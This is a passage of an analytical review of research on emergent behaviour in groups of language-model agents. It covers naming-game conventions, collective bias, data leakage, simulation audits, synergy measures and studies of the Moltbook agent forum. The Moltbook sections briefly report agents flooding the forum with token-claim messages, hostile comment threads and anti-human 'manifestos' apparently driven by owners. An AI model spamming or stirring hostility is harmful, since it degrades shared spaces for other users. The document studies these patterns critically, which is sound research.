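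Early claims about emergence in groups of language agents were mostly descriptive. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and colleagues gave one character in a simulated town the idea of a Valentine's Day party, and the characters then coordinated it. Project Sid (2024) let agents build societies in the video game Minecraft and claimed milestones towards an AI civilisation. La Malfa and colleagues object that Park and colleagues never formally define emergence, and that Project Sid mainly let the system run and then reported what looked interesting. They found that only a few of more than 60 papers mentioning emergent behaviour define a way to measure it.

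A description of a party in a simulated town does not show how much the interaction between the characters contributed to the party, because language models have already read about many parties. Biologists also study flocks of birds by watching them, as La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge, but the birds have not been given descriptions of flocking.

### The naming game

The naming game, which dates from the 1990s, models how a population could agree on a word without anyone in charge. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play it, usually in groups of 24 copies of the same model.

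At each step, a program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten. If they choose the same letter, both gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50. Agents earn nothing for agreement across the whole group. Each agent's prompt lists its last five meetings, with both players' choices and the points. The prompt describes a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and mentions neither a group nor a change of partner. The program shuffles the list of letters every time, so that agents cannot agree just by taking the first one.

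All four models reached such agreement anyway. At first several letters were about equally common, then one quickly took over until every agent used it. Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got there by round 15, and groups of the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters. (People had done much the same in a 2015 laboratory experiment by Centola and Baronchelli.)

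### How neutral agents produce a biased group

Some letters won much more often than others, although equally good letters should win equally often. Sometimes the reason was obvious. When groups could choose from the whole alphabet, they always settled on A, because individual agents overwhelmingly chose A from the start.

When choosing between Q and M with an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Groups nevertheless favoured M. Ashery and colleagues traced this to how agents respond to their first few meetings. An agent almost always repeats its letter after one success and switches after one failure. At this stage, agents still choose Q and M about equally often.

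The difference appears after two failures in a row. An agent that has just said Q and heard M switches to M 84.8% of the time, while an agent that has just said M and heard Q switches to Q only 45.1% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely memories, the probability of choosing M in the third meeting is 56.3%. Agents then encounter M more often, which makes them more likely to succeed with it and keep using it.

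So "unbiased" describes only an agent's first choice. The model already had a preference for M, which did not appear until the model had a history to respond to.

### Overturning a convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group holds to a convention. They filled every agent's memory with a single letter, then added agents that always said the other letter. Once there were enough of these committed agents, the rest of the group switched. In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold was about 25% of the group.

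The share of committed agents needed to change a group's convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had to give up. The lowest figure, for Llama 3 in groups of 48, amounts to one agent, and the highest, for Llama 2, is a majority. Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned the letter Q for M without any committed agents. Like groups of people, groups of models have a tipping point, but its level is not much like the human one.

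### Did the models already know the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the models developed these conventions spontaneously. Their two objections concern the program and the models' training data.

In the classic naming game, players who agree on a word delete all their other words, as *The influence of social status and network structure on consensus building* explains. Barrie and Törnberg found this rule in the study's code. They argue that if a success leaves an agent with only one word, it is trivial that the agent uses that word again.

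In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the original team answers that the rule is a standard part of the game, which alone would not remove the worry. Their better argument is that the rule treats all letters alike and so cannot explain why groups prefer M to Q. A later study by the same team also weakens the objection. Its agents remembered their last five meetings, deleted nothing after a success, and still agreed in nearly every case, although they had only two words to choose from.

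The other objection is data leakage, where a model's training data contained the test or published findings about it. The models' training data probably covered coordination games, so they may be reproducing a known result. To test this, Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models and asked each one ten times whether the game resembled a known theory, what to do after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They were less reliable at predicting convergence, though many did. GPT-4.1 answered all three questions correctly, although it did not use the term "naming game".

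Ashery and colleagues then asked eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. So GPT-4.1's prediction that the game would "converge" was apparently about two players, who would "lock in" their first successful choice for the rest of the game.

Sticking with the first choice that succeeds is a good strategy for two players, but it can keep a larger group from ever agreeing. Suppose agents A, B, C and D choose between Q and M. A and B meet and both say Q, then C and D meet and both say M. If all four keep repeating those choices, only two of the six possible pairs, A with B and C with D, will ever match. The success rate stays at one-third, and the group never forms a convention.

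Llama 3.1 did not play this way. Suppose A now meets C, so each has had one success followed by one failure. By the probabilities that Ashery and colleagues measured, A will switch to M 93.6% of the time and C will switch to Q 84.1% of the time. Multiplying these gives the chances for what the two say next:

| A says | C says | Probability | The group is then |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Q | 0.79 | still split two and two |
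| M | M | 0.15 | three to one for M |
| Q | Q | 0.05 | three to one for Q |
| Q | M | 0.01 | still split two and two |

Usually A and C swap letters. But about one time in five only one of them switches, which breaks the tie, and this favours M nearly three times as often as Q. The group can agree because agents are ready to give up a letter that once worked. They give up Q more readily than M, which also pushes the group towards M.

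### What the exchange settles

Barrie and Törnberg show that the models know what kind of game they are playing, so the study cannot support a claim that the models worked out the value of coordinating without prior knowledge. But Barrie and Törnberg do not show that this knowledge explains the results. An agent can know about coordination games without knowing whether to say Q or M, and the strategy GPT-4.1 described would leave groups divided.

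In their reply, Ashery and colleagues also point to the committed minorities and to Llama 3.1's unprompted switch. They argue that an agent reproducing a remembered outcome would keep the established letter. This is a fair point, but an agent that copied its recent partners' choices would also give in to a persistent minority. The takeovers show that agents respond to what happens in the game, which emergence requires, but they are no evidence that the agents understand the game.

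Both sides also rely on asking models about the game, but a model's answer is weak evidence of what influences its choices during play. Ashery and colleagues accept that leakage can spoil other experiments. When they informally tested models on the ultimatum game, a take-it-or-leave-it offer to split money, most said they had based their choices on the literature.

The agents in this game could not negotiate, because the only thing they learned from one another was a letter of the alphabet. City St George's press release, *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, therefore went further than the evidence when it quoted Baronchelli as saying that AI "negotiates, aligns, and sometimes disagrees over shared behaviours, just like us".

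### Why the size of the group matters

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the pattern arises in the group. When agents choose between two words and remember up to five meetings, an agent can have 1,365 different memories. For each memory, the researchers recorded in a table the probability a model gave each word. They then simulated groups whose agents used the table to choose their next word. The simulations closely matched runs with the models themselves and made it practical to study much larger groups.

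Agents in a group of 1,000 use the same table as agents in a group of three, so none of them can behave differently because it has recognised what large groups are supposed to do. Yet the size of the group changed the outcome. GPT-4o had no initial preference between the words "White" and "African", and its groups settled on "African" this often:

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
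|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a word that gets lucky in the first few meetings soon fills everyone's memory. In a large group the luck averages out, and even a slight tilt in how agents respond to their histories decides the result. Flint and colleagues describe the limit of a very large group with the equation

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt}=-x_k+\sum_i\sum_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j)$$

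Here $x_k$ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The first term counts agents leaving state k and the second counts those arriving. The equation is deterministic, so it always gives the same outcome for a group that starts with empty memories. The group size at which real outcomes became this predictable ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

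Across eleven word pairs and four models, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes created one where they had none, and sometimes reversed one. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Models with almost the same initial preference could also settle on different words. Between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen's QwQ and Microsoft's Phi-4 chose "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 chose "his". Large Llama groups never agreed on a word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

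Flint and colleagues call these effects "collective misalignment", meaning a gap between what single agents prefer and what the group does, not a conflict with human values. Asking one model for its first choice can therefore mislead a tester about how a thousand copies will behave. But the complete table also comes from a single model, so the tester could predict the group's behaviour without running a group. This makes the conventions weakly emergent under a common distinction that La Malfa and colleagues mention: emergence is weak if one can derive the pattern from the underlying system, and strong if the pattern needs new laws.

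The table also shows that agents need very little to form a convention. It is a list of 1,365 probabilities with no theory of mind, and the programs in the original naming game were even simpler. Forming a convention therefore does not show that a group's members are socially competent.

### When models stand in for people

Recognition is a bigger problem for researchers who use groups of language models to study human society. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) proposes six requirements for such simulations and reports an audit of 576 studies from 350 papers. The audit's percentages exclude studies that reported too little to judge.

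| Principle | Requirement | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background or character | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents cannot tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
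| Realism | The researchers compare the outcome with data about people | 36.1% |

Only 14 studies met all six. To test unawareness, the auditors showed the studies' instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what each simulation was meant to investigate. The models were right in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% in a pilot with older models. The auditors concluded that the problem grows as models improve. That is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the choice of studies may explain some of the difference.

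The figure for minimal control is less reliable because it also comes from language models' judgements, which varied widely. GPT-5.6 Terra classified 28.0% of the studies as free of steering, and Gemini 3.7 Flash classified 73.1% that way.

The team also reran five published experiments after correcting what it considered their flaws. In a simulation of how fake news spreads, the original prompt told agents that humans often show confirmation bias and that they should too. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8%. In a study of rumours, the original prompt told agents to pass a message on "as accurately as possible". When the researchers removed this phrase, the message changed faster along the chain. These results suggest that both original experiments had partly measured whether models follow instructions.

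Another rerun concerned social balance, the theory that people avoid such tensions as being friends with two enemies. The share of balanced trios fell from 60.7% to 34.4% when agents had to infer relationships from conversation instead of reading them in a list. Testing the changes separately suggested that hiding the purpose of the experiment mattered most, while interaction alone made hardly any difference. (If three mutual relationships were each friendly or hostile by coin toss, 62.5% of trios would count as balanced under the definition used, so even the original figure is not much of a sign that agents seek balance.)

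Herd behaviour also weakened when agents heard others' opinions in a discussion instead of reading a tally. This result is harder to interpret, because a discussion conveys the majority view less clearly, and people might also follow the majority less in that setting. The fifth finding held up, as a few agents still became much better connected than the rest when agents made friends through conversation and could no longer see how many friends others had.

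*The PIMMUR Principles* explicitly exempts studies concerned only with how a group of machines behaves. Ashery and colleagues say that they do not use models as substitutes for people, so the audit does not undermine their main finding. It would apply if somebody used the models' tipping points to predict how people would abandon a norm.

### Measuring coordination between agents that do different things

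Coordination in which each member of a group does something different is harder to detect than agreement on a word. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for such coordination in the guessing game described earlier, where ten agents' separate guesses have to add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learn only whether their sum was too high or too low.

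Suppose ten agents are trying to make their guesses add up to 60, and each guesses 10, for a sum of 100. They are told that this is too high, so each lowers its guess to 4, and the sum falls to 40. If they all keep reacting the same way, the group may swing above and below the target for a long time. It does better if some agents adjust their guesses while others keep theirs.

Riedl's measure uses mutual information, written I(X;Y), which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces one's uncertainty about Y. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a lamp lights up if the results differ. One coin alone says nothing about the lamp, but the two together settle it, which is worth one bit. Information that is available only from the parts taken together is called synergy. If both coins always landed the same way and the lamp lit up for heads, either coin would be enough, and the information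 would be redundant. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, set out the full division for two sources:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\text{redundant}+\text{unique}_1+\text{unique}_2+\text{synergistic}$$

A complete division becomes unmanageable with ten agents, so one of Riedl's tests uses a shortcut:

$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{k=1}^{n}I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

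V is the group's error, the sum of the guesses minus the target, and $X_k$ is agent k's guess compared with an equal share of the target. The score is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the separate guesses do when their contributions are added up. If the lamp in the first coin example keeps its state for another step, its current state predicts the next one perfectly, while neither coin alone helps predict it, so S = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. With the identical coins, each coin predicts the lamp perfectly, so S = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Because redundancy lowers the score, a negative score does not rule out synergy.

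Short games can also produce positive scores by chance, so Riedl compared the results with data shuffled in two ways. The first mixes up which agent made which guess, to break any link to an agent's identity. The second shifts the agents' guesses in time, which keeps each agent's own pattern but breaks its alignment with the others.

GPT-4.1 agents played in three conditions, with 200 groups in each. In the plain condition, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona with a job, a personality and values. In the third, agents had personas and were also told to think about what the others might do.

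The score was above its baseline in all three conditions, and a separate test on pairs of agents gave consistent results. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold in the shuffle test, no more than expected by chance. The evidence therefore comes from pooling many groups, and calling any particular group synergistic would be risky.

Agents with personas differed from one another more consistently, for example with one always guessing lower than the rest, and the added instruction strengthened this effect. The guesses of three agents gave much information about the group's next error only when the instruction was included, a sign that the group had settled into a stable pattern. No condition had the instruction without personas, so the experiment cannot show whether the instruction alone would have been enough.

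Success rates were about the same in all three conditions, with no significant differences. Riedl found that neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but that groups with more of both did better, and interprets this as evidence that groups need shared aims as well as different roles. An analysis of whether the instruction helped by increasing synergy was inconclusive (p = 0.053). The plain groups also showed synergy but failed to coordinate usefully, so a positive synergy score does not measure cooperation. Riedl warns against treating synergy as evidence of sophisticated cognition, since much simpler systems show such structure too.

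Riedl and Rosas propose synergy as a general test, under which behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcome of a task. This conflicts with the definition used by Ashery and colleagues, who would call the agreement at the end of a naming game emergent because of how it came about. Once the game has ended, anyone who knows one agent's word knows everyone's, so the information is entirely redundant and the agreement would fail Riedl and Rosas's test, although the meetings that led to it might pass.

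## Whether agents on Moltbook change one another

Agents in the naming game changed their letters because of what their partners said, but each choice depended only on the last few meetings. An agent whose memory was wiped would have started again as though it had never met anyone. People often keep what they pick up from others. Someone who spends a few years abroad may still have the manners and opinions they learned there a decade after coming home.

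One agent influences another when something it does changes how the other behaves. Socialisation is a lasting change in an agent caused by interaction. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) uses a similar definition for AI agents, and excludes changes that would have happened anyway or that came from outside events. Two agents can influence each other throughout a long conversation without any socialisation, if each then behaves as it did before.

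A language agent's parameters usually stay fixed while it runs, so a lasting change would have to be in the text it works from, such as its stored notes or instructions. Even if a change appears, it is hard to show that interaction caused it. Two agents may have grown alike because they read the same news, or one may have chosen to talk to the other because they were already alike.

### A forum for agents and their owners

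Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is the largest place to look for agents changing one another. It resembles Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topical communities called submolts. People may read it, but only agents are supposed to write.

Each agent has a human owner, who configures it with text files. According to *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), these files cover the agent's beliefs and personality, how it posts and responds to others, and what it carries over from one session to the next. Most agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that starts them on a schedule, usually every four hours or more. The agent then browses the forum, decides whether to write anything, and stops until its next scheduled run. Moltbook also gives agents instructions that suggest topics, such as something they helped "your human" with that day.

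The number of registered agents is a poor guide to how many take part. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports over 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February. But security researchers had found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed at the end of January, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026). The forum has stayed active after the excitement of its first weeks. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026, revised October) counts over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

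That paper also finds several patterns familiar from human forums. For example, a few agents and posts get most of the activity, and interest in a post fades in a similar way. But Holtz (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* that large-scale patterns like these also arise in systems that are not social. Finding out whether agents influence one another requires following individual agents over time.

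### Three tests for a change in what agents write

Li and colleagues analyzed about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments from the forum's opening to 8 February. They used a sentence-embedding model, a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar content. The distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, so identical texts have a distance of 0. Averaging the lists for several of an agent's posts gives a rough summary of what it was writing about.

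The simplest test compares the first half of an agent's posts with the second half. Most agents with at least ten posts changed only modestly, and the most active changed least. The changes had no common direction, and agents were as likely to move away from the forum's average content as towards it, which is some evidence against general convergence. But the test has no baseline for how much two halves of a history would differ by chance. An average over five posts also varies more than one over fifty, which may partly explain why the most active agents changed least. The changes would also lack a common direction if each agent had adapted to a different submolt.

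In the second test, Li and colleagues asked whether agents write more of what earns votes. They took ten consecutive posts by one agent, picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and then looked at the agent's next ten posts. Net progress is

$$NP=\Delta_{\text{low}}-\Delta_{\text{high}}$$

where each Δ is the distance from the next ten posts to one of the two groups, minus the distance from the current ten posts to that group. Suppose an agent's current posts lie 0.30 from both groups. Its next posts lie 0.25 from the high-scored group and 0.34 from the low-scored one. Then the two changes are −0.05 and 0.04, and NP = 0.04 − (−0.05) = 0.09. The agent has moved towards what the forum liked and away from what it didn't.

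The current ten posts include the three popular ones, so the next ten will usually lie a little further from those three even if the votes had no effect. The same is true of the unpopular ones, so subtracting one change from the other roughly cancels the error. Li and colleagues also shuffled the scores among the ten posts and calculated NP again. The real values were centred on zero and overlapped almost completely with the shuffled ones, so on average votes made no visible difference to what agents wrote next.

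The third test checked whether agents' posts became more similar to posts they had commented on. For each comment, Li and colleagues compared the post with the agent's 20 posts before the comment and its 20 posts after. If a cooking agent comments on a post about chess and its average similarity to that post rises from 0.20 to 0.26, the change is 0.06. Such a change could occur only because the whole forum had started writing about chess, so as a baseline Li and colleagues repeated the calculation with random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. The real changes were again centred on zero and looked much like the baseline. Both tests gave the same result when Li and colleagues compared short sequences of words instead of embeddings.

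They conclude that agents on Moltbook interact "without listening". The two tests with baselines are good evidence that a vote or comment doesn't usually have a large effect on an agent's topics, but weaker evidence that agents don't influence one another at all.

Interaction could change an agent without changing its topic. Suppose a cooking agent recommends a recipe, another agent explains that it is unsafe, and the first agent never recommends it again. The influence would be clear and lasting, but the agent would still be writing about cooking, and its average embedding would hardly move. An agent could also learn whom to trust or when to stay silent without any effect on these measures. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, caution that embedding distances also respond to genre, length and a model's characteristic phrasing, so two texts can look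 different without differing much in content.

The votes may also have been a poor signal. The highest-scoring post in the first nine days had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 times the number of agents in the dataset that records it. Ordinary approval can hardly have produced that score, so an agent that ignored scores on this forum was not necessarily ignoring its peers. A few accounts also got most of the upvotes. If an agent's ten posts all scored about the same, dividing them into high and low was close to arbitrary, and even an agent that responded to votes could learn nothing from them.

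The comment test's sample has a similar problem. The average author wrote about seven posts, while the test used up to 40 per agent, so it mostly covers unusually prolific accounts. Three accounts wrote about a quarter of all the comments, so some of these prolific accounts were probably spammers, which would keep posting the same advertisement regardless of what other agents wrote.

### Who answers whom

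Ordinary conversational influence requires conversation, and agents on Moltbook had little of it. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) analysed nine days of activity by 27,269 agents. They found that 88.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and that fewer than one in a thousand were two or more levels below these direct replies. Of 148,273 pairs of agents in which one had replied to the other, only 4.1% had replies in both directions. Holtz, who studied the first three and a half days, found that 93.5% of comments received no reply.

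Holtz nevertheless gives a reciprocity of 19.7%, almost five times as high. Part of the difference is that Holtz counted directed links rather than pairs of agents. Suppose A and B have replied to each other, and A has also replied to C, who never answered. One of the two pairs is reciprocal (50%), but two of the three links are (67%), because A to B and B to A count separately. Counted as pairs, Holtz's data give about 10.9%, which is still more than Zhang and colleagues found. The rest of the difference may be due to the period studied, since the forum was much smaller in its first days.

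Ning Li also counted links and got a reciprocity of only 1.09%. That figure is probably too low, because the data contained the full threads for just 11.6% of comments. If A's comment on B's post is in the data but B's comment on A's post is missing, the pair looks one-sided. All the studies found low reciprocity, but the figure depends heavily on how and when one measures it.

Zhang and colleagues call this an "illusion of sociality", because agents wrote at length about community but hardly talked to one another. They report that the quarter of agents that used the most language about identity, such as "consciousness" and "autonomy", interacted with 38% fewer partners than the quarter below them, and that nearly half of the submolts became inactive within an hour of their creation. Consistent with this, Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact copies of other messages.

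The forum contained little mutual exchange, but the data do not show how much of this was due to the models and how much to the software around them. An agent that wakes every four hours may find that a thread has moved on, and it can only answer replies that its harness shows it. OpenClaw can also wake an agent when another mentions it by name, but few first contacts came through mentions. People who could read their mail only a few times a day and had to search for replies to their own letters would not have deep conversations either.

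### Evidence that agents do respond

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, study a longer record, which covers 148,000 agents up to the end of February. They report that agents post more after a success, uphold local norms, and pass on hostility. Each of these would be a form of influence, so the findings seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues.

Feng and colleagues found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what share of the agent's posts came after it. They took a share above 50% as a sign that the reward had encouraged the agent. The share averaged about 60% among the agents with the most karma, the forum's running total of approval. It fell steadily to about 35% among agents with middling karma, so even by this standard only the more popular agents responded to success.

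The standard is also questionable. If an agent's most popular post were equally likely to be any of its n posts, the expected share of posts that come after it would be (n − 1)/2n, or 43% for seven posts, the average in this dataset. So 35% may not mean that agents were discouraged, and 60% is above what chance would give. But popular posts need not be randomly placed. Suppose an agent writes ten posts at a steady pace, and the third gets the most votes because the whole forum was busier that week. The share after that post is 70%, although the agent never changed its behaviour. Unlike Li and colleagues, Feng and colleagues did not compare their result with shuffled votes, a comparison that would at least have shown what to expect by chance.

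Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of agents wrote posts less like their declared personas after their most popular post than before it. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. They interpret this as drift caused by rewards, but they also report that agents' posts in general become less like their personas over the first week. On 9 February, 96% of posts were machine-readable messages claiming units of a home-made digital token, and such messages made up more than half of all posts in the dataset. Unless Feng and colleagues excluded them from this comparison, the messages would have made later posts less similar to almost any persona, whether or not the agent had ever received a vote.

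That flood did provoke a reaction. Feng and colleagues looked at 160 submolts unrelated to tokens and found 886 posts discussing the messages. About a third of these posts were complaints, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs". Complaints appeared in 21 of 30 submolts that had received and discussed the messages, and in 30 of 60 that had discussed them without receiving any.

These agents were clearly responding to what others had done. It is less clear whether they were enforcing a norm, since there is no evidence that any agent stopped posting the messages because of a complaint. They also may not have learned the norm on Moltbook. Language models are trained on many complaints about spam on human forums, so an agent might object in the same way on its first day. A stronger sign of local norms is that a language model judging examples found at least one recognisable style of post in 130 of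 189 larger submolts. But a submolt's name and description might be enough to lead agents to a common style without influencing one another.

Hostility also tended to cluster. When a post was hostile towards another agent, 13.7% of the comments under it were hostile too, compared with 3.6% under other posts. When the first comment was hostile, the hostile share of later comments rose from 11.1% to 25.9%. Feng and colleagues call this contagion, but a quarrelsome topic could produce both the first hostile comment and the later ones, even if no agent read the others' comments. Most hostile comments got no reply, and the few replies were mainly neutral. If hostility were contagious, one would expect more hostile replies.

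The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Li and colleagues looked for lasting changes in the content of an agent's posts, while Feng and colleagues mostly measured how much agents posted or how they reacted in the moment. An agent that complains about spam but posts as usual afterwards has responded without being socialised. The studies overlap most on how votes affect content, but even there both results could be true, because an agent can move away from its persona without moving towards whatever was popular. The comparison with shuffled votes makes Li and colleagues' result more convincing.

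### Separating the agent from its owner

If an agent did start writing differently after a popular post, its owner might have seen the votes and told it to write more of the same. The forum's data would look the same whether the owner or the agent had responded to the votes.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li tries to distinguish autonomous agents from those under human influence by the timing of their posts. An agent on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner can prompt it at any time. The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. Four intervals of 4 hours each have a coefficient of 0, while intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but a coefficient of about 1.3. Ning Li classifies agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as under human influence.

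Ning Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. More than four-fifths of all agents had too few posts to classify. Li then looked for the first appearance of six kinds of content that had made headlines, including claims of consciousness, manifestos against humanity, and Crustafarianism, a mock religion about crustaceans. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. The phrase "my human", which many observers found striking, matched wording in Moltbook's instructions.

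The finding about origins is weaker than it looks, because only four of the six first authors had posted enough to be classified. The autonomous group is so small that four classifiable agents picked at random would include none of its members about half the time. The better evidence is that all six kinds of content became rarer after a shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents. Manifestos against humanity fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%. This suggests that the manifestos depended on a few committed owners, although a joke can also lose its appeal without a shutdown.

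The shutdown was also supposed to validate the timing measure, but the paper's account of it is inconsistent. The paper reports in one place that human-influenced agents returned first, and in another that scheduled agents did. It also gives the shutdown's length as 44 hours, but the dates it lists are about 68 hours apart. The restart date is probably wrong, because Li and colleagues recorded heavy activity on 2 February, a day before the stated restart. The content of posts did not support the classification either. Agents with irregular timing were no more likely than regular ones to show signs of advertising or of carrying out a set task.

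Using timing to look for social behaviour has a more basic problem. A scheduled agent decides each time it wakes whether to post. If it posts only when it finds something interesting, its intervals will be irregular, whereas an agent that ignores the forum can post every four hours. The measure could therefore classify the most responsive agents as controlled by their owners. Regular timing does not show independence either, since the owner wrote the instructions the agent follows.

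Other signs of human direction are more straightforward. Zhang and colleagues found that 13.7% of agents showed signs of coordination under a shared owner, such as numbered names or duplicate content. One operation posted the same message 2,411 times under 136 names. They also found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and inferred from this that owners mostly ran their agents interactively. That is plausible, though agents running on office computers would follow the same hours without prompting.

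Between July and September 2026, Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53, most of whom had agents that wrote unusually distinctive posts. Nearly all the surveyed owners had changed their agent's setup, and about two-thirds did so at least weekly. One interviewed owner had started his agent on food affordability, then broadened its focus to finance when he noticed that it was "always responding to the same stuff". Another had given his agent books that had influenced him, and avoided setting it a narrow task.

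These accounts make socialisation harder to identify, because an owner's edits could always be the cause when an agent's posts change over several weeks. But other agents may also influence an agent through its owner. Of the 50 owners who answered the question, 34 said that reactions from other agents had influenced their own agent quite a bit or a great deal. If an owner rewrites an agent's instructions in response to other agents' replies, the interaction has led to a lasting change in the agent, even though a person made the change. This would count as socialisation under the definition above, although most people would probably credit the owner.

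The owners' impressions are not strong evidence that agents influence one another directly. People who run an agent as a hobby may be inclined to think it has developed, and fewer than one in five of those invited completed the survey. All 11 people interviewed were men, and most worked in technology. The survey is most useful as evidence of how often owners intervene, which they are well placed to know.

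### What changed over the following months

Lai and colleagues also analysed a much longer record of 13.5 million posts and comments up to mid-June. They focused on about 30,000 agents that ran on a regular schedule. For each week, they measured how varied each agent's writing was and how different it was from the most similar texts by other agents. On their scale, two unrelated Reddit posts are about 0.89 apart.

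Over an agent's first four weeks, the variety of its writing fell by 0.013 per week, from a typical level of about 0.5, and its distance from other agents fell by 0.0024 per week, from about 0.3. Reddit users showed neither decline. So agents became more repetitive and, on average, very slightly more alike. This is in tension with Li and colleagues' finding that agents did not move towards the forum's average. But their data covered less than two weeks, in which a drift this slow would have been easy to miss, and Lai and colleagues compared each text with its nearest neighbours rather than with the forum's average.

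The narrowing is much better established than the convergence. Lai and colleagues also found narrowing when they compared agents of different ages in the same week, which rules out a change that affected the entire forum at once. The same comparison for convergence, measured by distance from other agents, gave a smaller estimate that could be zero. Only 45% of the agents they followed for at least four weeks became more like their peers, so the average convergence includes a lot of movement in the other direction.

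Even if agents reliably converged, that would not show that they had influenced one another. An agent whose notes fill up with its own earlier posts might well repeat itself more each week. If many agents run on similar models and repeat the themes those models tend to produce, they will also grow alike. To separate these effects from influence, researchers would need to compare the agents with similar ones that kept posting over the same period but could not read the forum.

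Lai and colleagues also found that when a submolt had a larger share of novel agents than usual, the other agents there wrote more varied posts. Each additional percentage point of novel agents was associated with about 0.3% more variety. Novel agents also received more replies, so they may have influenced the others. But an interesting event that week could equally have led everyone to write more varied posts. The estimate was positive in every version of the analysis but not always precise, and Lai and colleagues do not claim that the novel agents caused the increase.

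### Agents with a reason to cooperate

An agent on Moltbook has little to gain from changing in response to comments, unless its owner has given it a goal such as earning karma. By contrast, agents in the naming game gained points by matching their partners, and they changed their choices readily.

The messages that claimed tokens were an exception, since their senders stood to gain. Li and colleagues found the practice in thousands of posts, and infer that agents can coordinate quickly and on a large scale when there is a reward for it. But their data do not show that agents picked up the practice from one another. An owner who had heard of a token could have told an agent to claim some, and the message that one operation posted under 136 names was a token claim.

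An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose several hundred agents get the same difficult task and can write to one another on a message board, and most of them adopt the same plan. They may have persuaded one another, but agents that run on the same model and face the same obstacle might also have come up with the plan independently. A second group with the same task but no board would show how many agents choose that plan on their own.

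Even if the messages persuaded most of the agents, this would be influence over a shared task, not yet socialisation. Socialisation would require the agents to behave differently in a later task, after the board and its messages were gone. Until somebody runs such a comparison, Moltbook is doubtful evidence of what language agents can do together. Agents that wake every few hours, seldom get an answer and usually have little at stake might influence one another very little, even if they could cooperate well elsewhere.

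## How a test can separate competence from imitation

Agents' behavior on Moltbook may be a poor guide to their abilities. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what a system does on some occasion, from competence, which is its underlying ability, using terms the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip in performance but still knows that the past tense is "swam."

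Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines should distinguish performance from competence as carefully as developmental psychologists do. Babies stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on something, so they apparently expect things to fall and drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one of them sign language instead. He learned some signs but not the grammar, which made it harder to attribute chimpanzees' failure to learn language to their vocal tract.

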